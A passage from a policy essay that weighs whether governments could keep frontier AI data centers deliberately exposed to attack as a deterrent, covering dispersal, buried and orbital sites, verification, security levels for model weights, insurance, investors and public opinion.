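A rival would have to destroy more sites to stop a developer that could train a model across many data centers. If the rival has enough missiles to destroy three sites, it can eliminate a project located at three sites, but only 15 percent of one spread evenly across 20. A large company may already own the buildings, but it would need better software and faster links between them. A satellite photograph would not reveal either of these changes.

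Dispersal is hard to combine with protection against theft. Under the draft standard, any area with direct access to the protected weights must be inside one facility, with a physical limit on how fast data can leave. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues say that this might make training across distant sites infeasible, or require very different methods, such as combining the results once a day. For now, a company that disperses its project to survive missiles gives spies more to attack. This is a reason to keep the project concentrated, which helps to preserve some exposure to missiles, but that could change if researchers found training methods that need less communication.

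#### Buried and orbital data centers

Burying a data center would be much slower. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction would take three to five times as long as usual and the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. If an ordinary site took 18 months, a buried one would take 4.5 to 7.5 years. It might also be too small by the time it opened, since adding ten times as many chips to a finished underground site would be prohibitively difficult. A rival would have years to notice the digging and then object or sabotage the work. The ban on bunkers that Barnett and Scher suggested would therefore be among the easier rules to check.

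Data centers in orbit would be visible too. They can shed heat only by radiating it. A flat radiator at 27 degrees Celsius that emits from both sides sheds about 0.9 kilowatts per square meter, so a one-gigawatt data center would need at least 1.1 square kilometers of radiators. Its solar panels would cover an even larger area. Hotter radiators could be smaller, but no state could secretly launch and operate anything close to this size.

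An orbital site might suit supporters of exposure because most criminals with drones couldn't reach it, only a few countries have ever destroyed a satellite, and destroying one would kill no bystanders on the ground. But an owner could divide the gigawatt among 1,000 satellites, forcing an attacker to hit hundreds of them, and the debris would endanger the attacker's own satellites. Hackers could still try to break in through the radio links or ground stations.

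#### Verifying that a site is still weak

Because of these differences, the absence of some kinds of hardening is much easier to verify than the absence of others. Satellites or inspectors can confirm that a data center has no bunker or missile defense. To prove that the software still has a usable flaw, the owner would have to show the flaw to its rival, which could immediately use it to steal the model. The owner could also repair the flaw the next day.

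Inspectors could instead check that a company had not installed the physical features of level 5, such as a completely isolated network. But Anthropic says isolation would have kept its models out of other organizations' systems, so an agreement that banned it would make rivals' promises easier to check but accidents more likely. A verifiable understanding about exposure would probably have to cover only buildings and their defenses, not cybersecurity.

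### Who would have to agree

Private companies own most of the American data centers that a government would be promising to leave exposed. They have little incentive to reach level 5 because, according to *AI Security Priorities*, each extra layer of protection costs much more than the last, while most of the benefit goes to the rest of society. The agenda also says that level 5 requires government help, for example with counterintelligence. A government could therefore preserve much of the present exposure by withholding that help, without ordering any company to weaken its defenses.

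A government promise not to help companies protect their data centers would be easier to arrange than a ban on protection, and a rival could look for some signs in public budgets that it was being kept. But the promise would be fragile, because a later government could start helping at any time, and a company that had suffered a serious theft would demand help.

Insurers are unlikely to cover the risk. Amazon reportedly gave customers about $150 million in credits because of the strikes on its Gulf data centers, and Caplan-Fisher (2026), in *Amazon loses $150M after drones hit its data centers*, quotes an insurance specialist who says policies typically exclude war. Covert sabotage could lead to long disputes over whether a foreign government was responsible. If a $50 billion data center had a 2 percent chance of being destroyed each year, its owner would face an expected loss of $1 billion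 a year, before counting lost business.

A government that asked companies to bear this risk for the sake of peace would probably have to insure them itself. That might make its promise more believable, because publicly committing to pay for destroyed data centers would show that officials had accepted the possibility of an attack. However, the cost would be large, and legislators might object to it.

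Investors would want compensation as well. Patel (2026) writes in *Iranian Attacks on GCC Data Centers Put Tech Infrastructure Investment Risks* that foreign investors and insurers began to reconsider the risks of building in the Gulf after the strikes. Governments had tried to prevent those attacks. A site that a government had agreed not to defend would be harder to finance, and its builders might prefer a country without such an agreement.

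Public policy already favors more protection for data centers. RUSI notes that the European Union, Britain and the United States treat them as critical or essential infrastructure. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organizations exposed to AI-assisted attacks and calls for urgent investment. A government would struggle to urge hospitals and banks to improve their security while telling the data centers they rely on to stay vulnerable.

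Leaving data centers undefended would put services that voters rely on at risk, as well as research projects. According to American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026), AI agents already manage complex tasks in banking, health care, transportation and emergency response. Separating frontier training from these services would make the exposure less alarming, but it would also reduce the loss a rival could threaten.

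Many Americans dislike data centers, and Brookings reports that some counties have stopped new construction while several states consider doing the same. They object to the centers' use of electricity, water and land and to the small number of jobs, so they might welcome a limit on building but might still reject a foreign government's right to bomb existing ones. A president could avoid that argument by never announcing the policy, but China would then see only the weak security it sees today, with no promise that it will stay weak.
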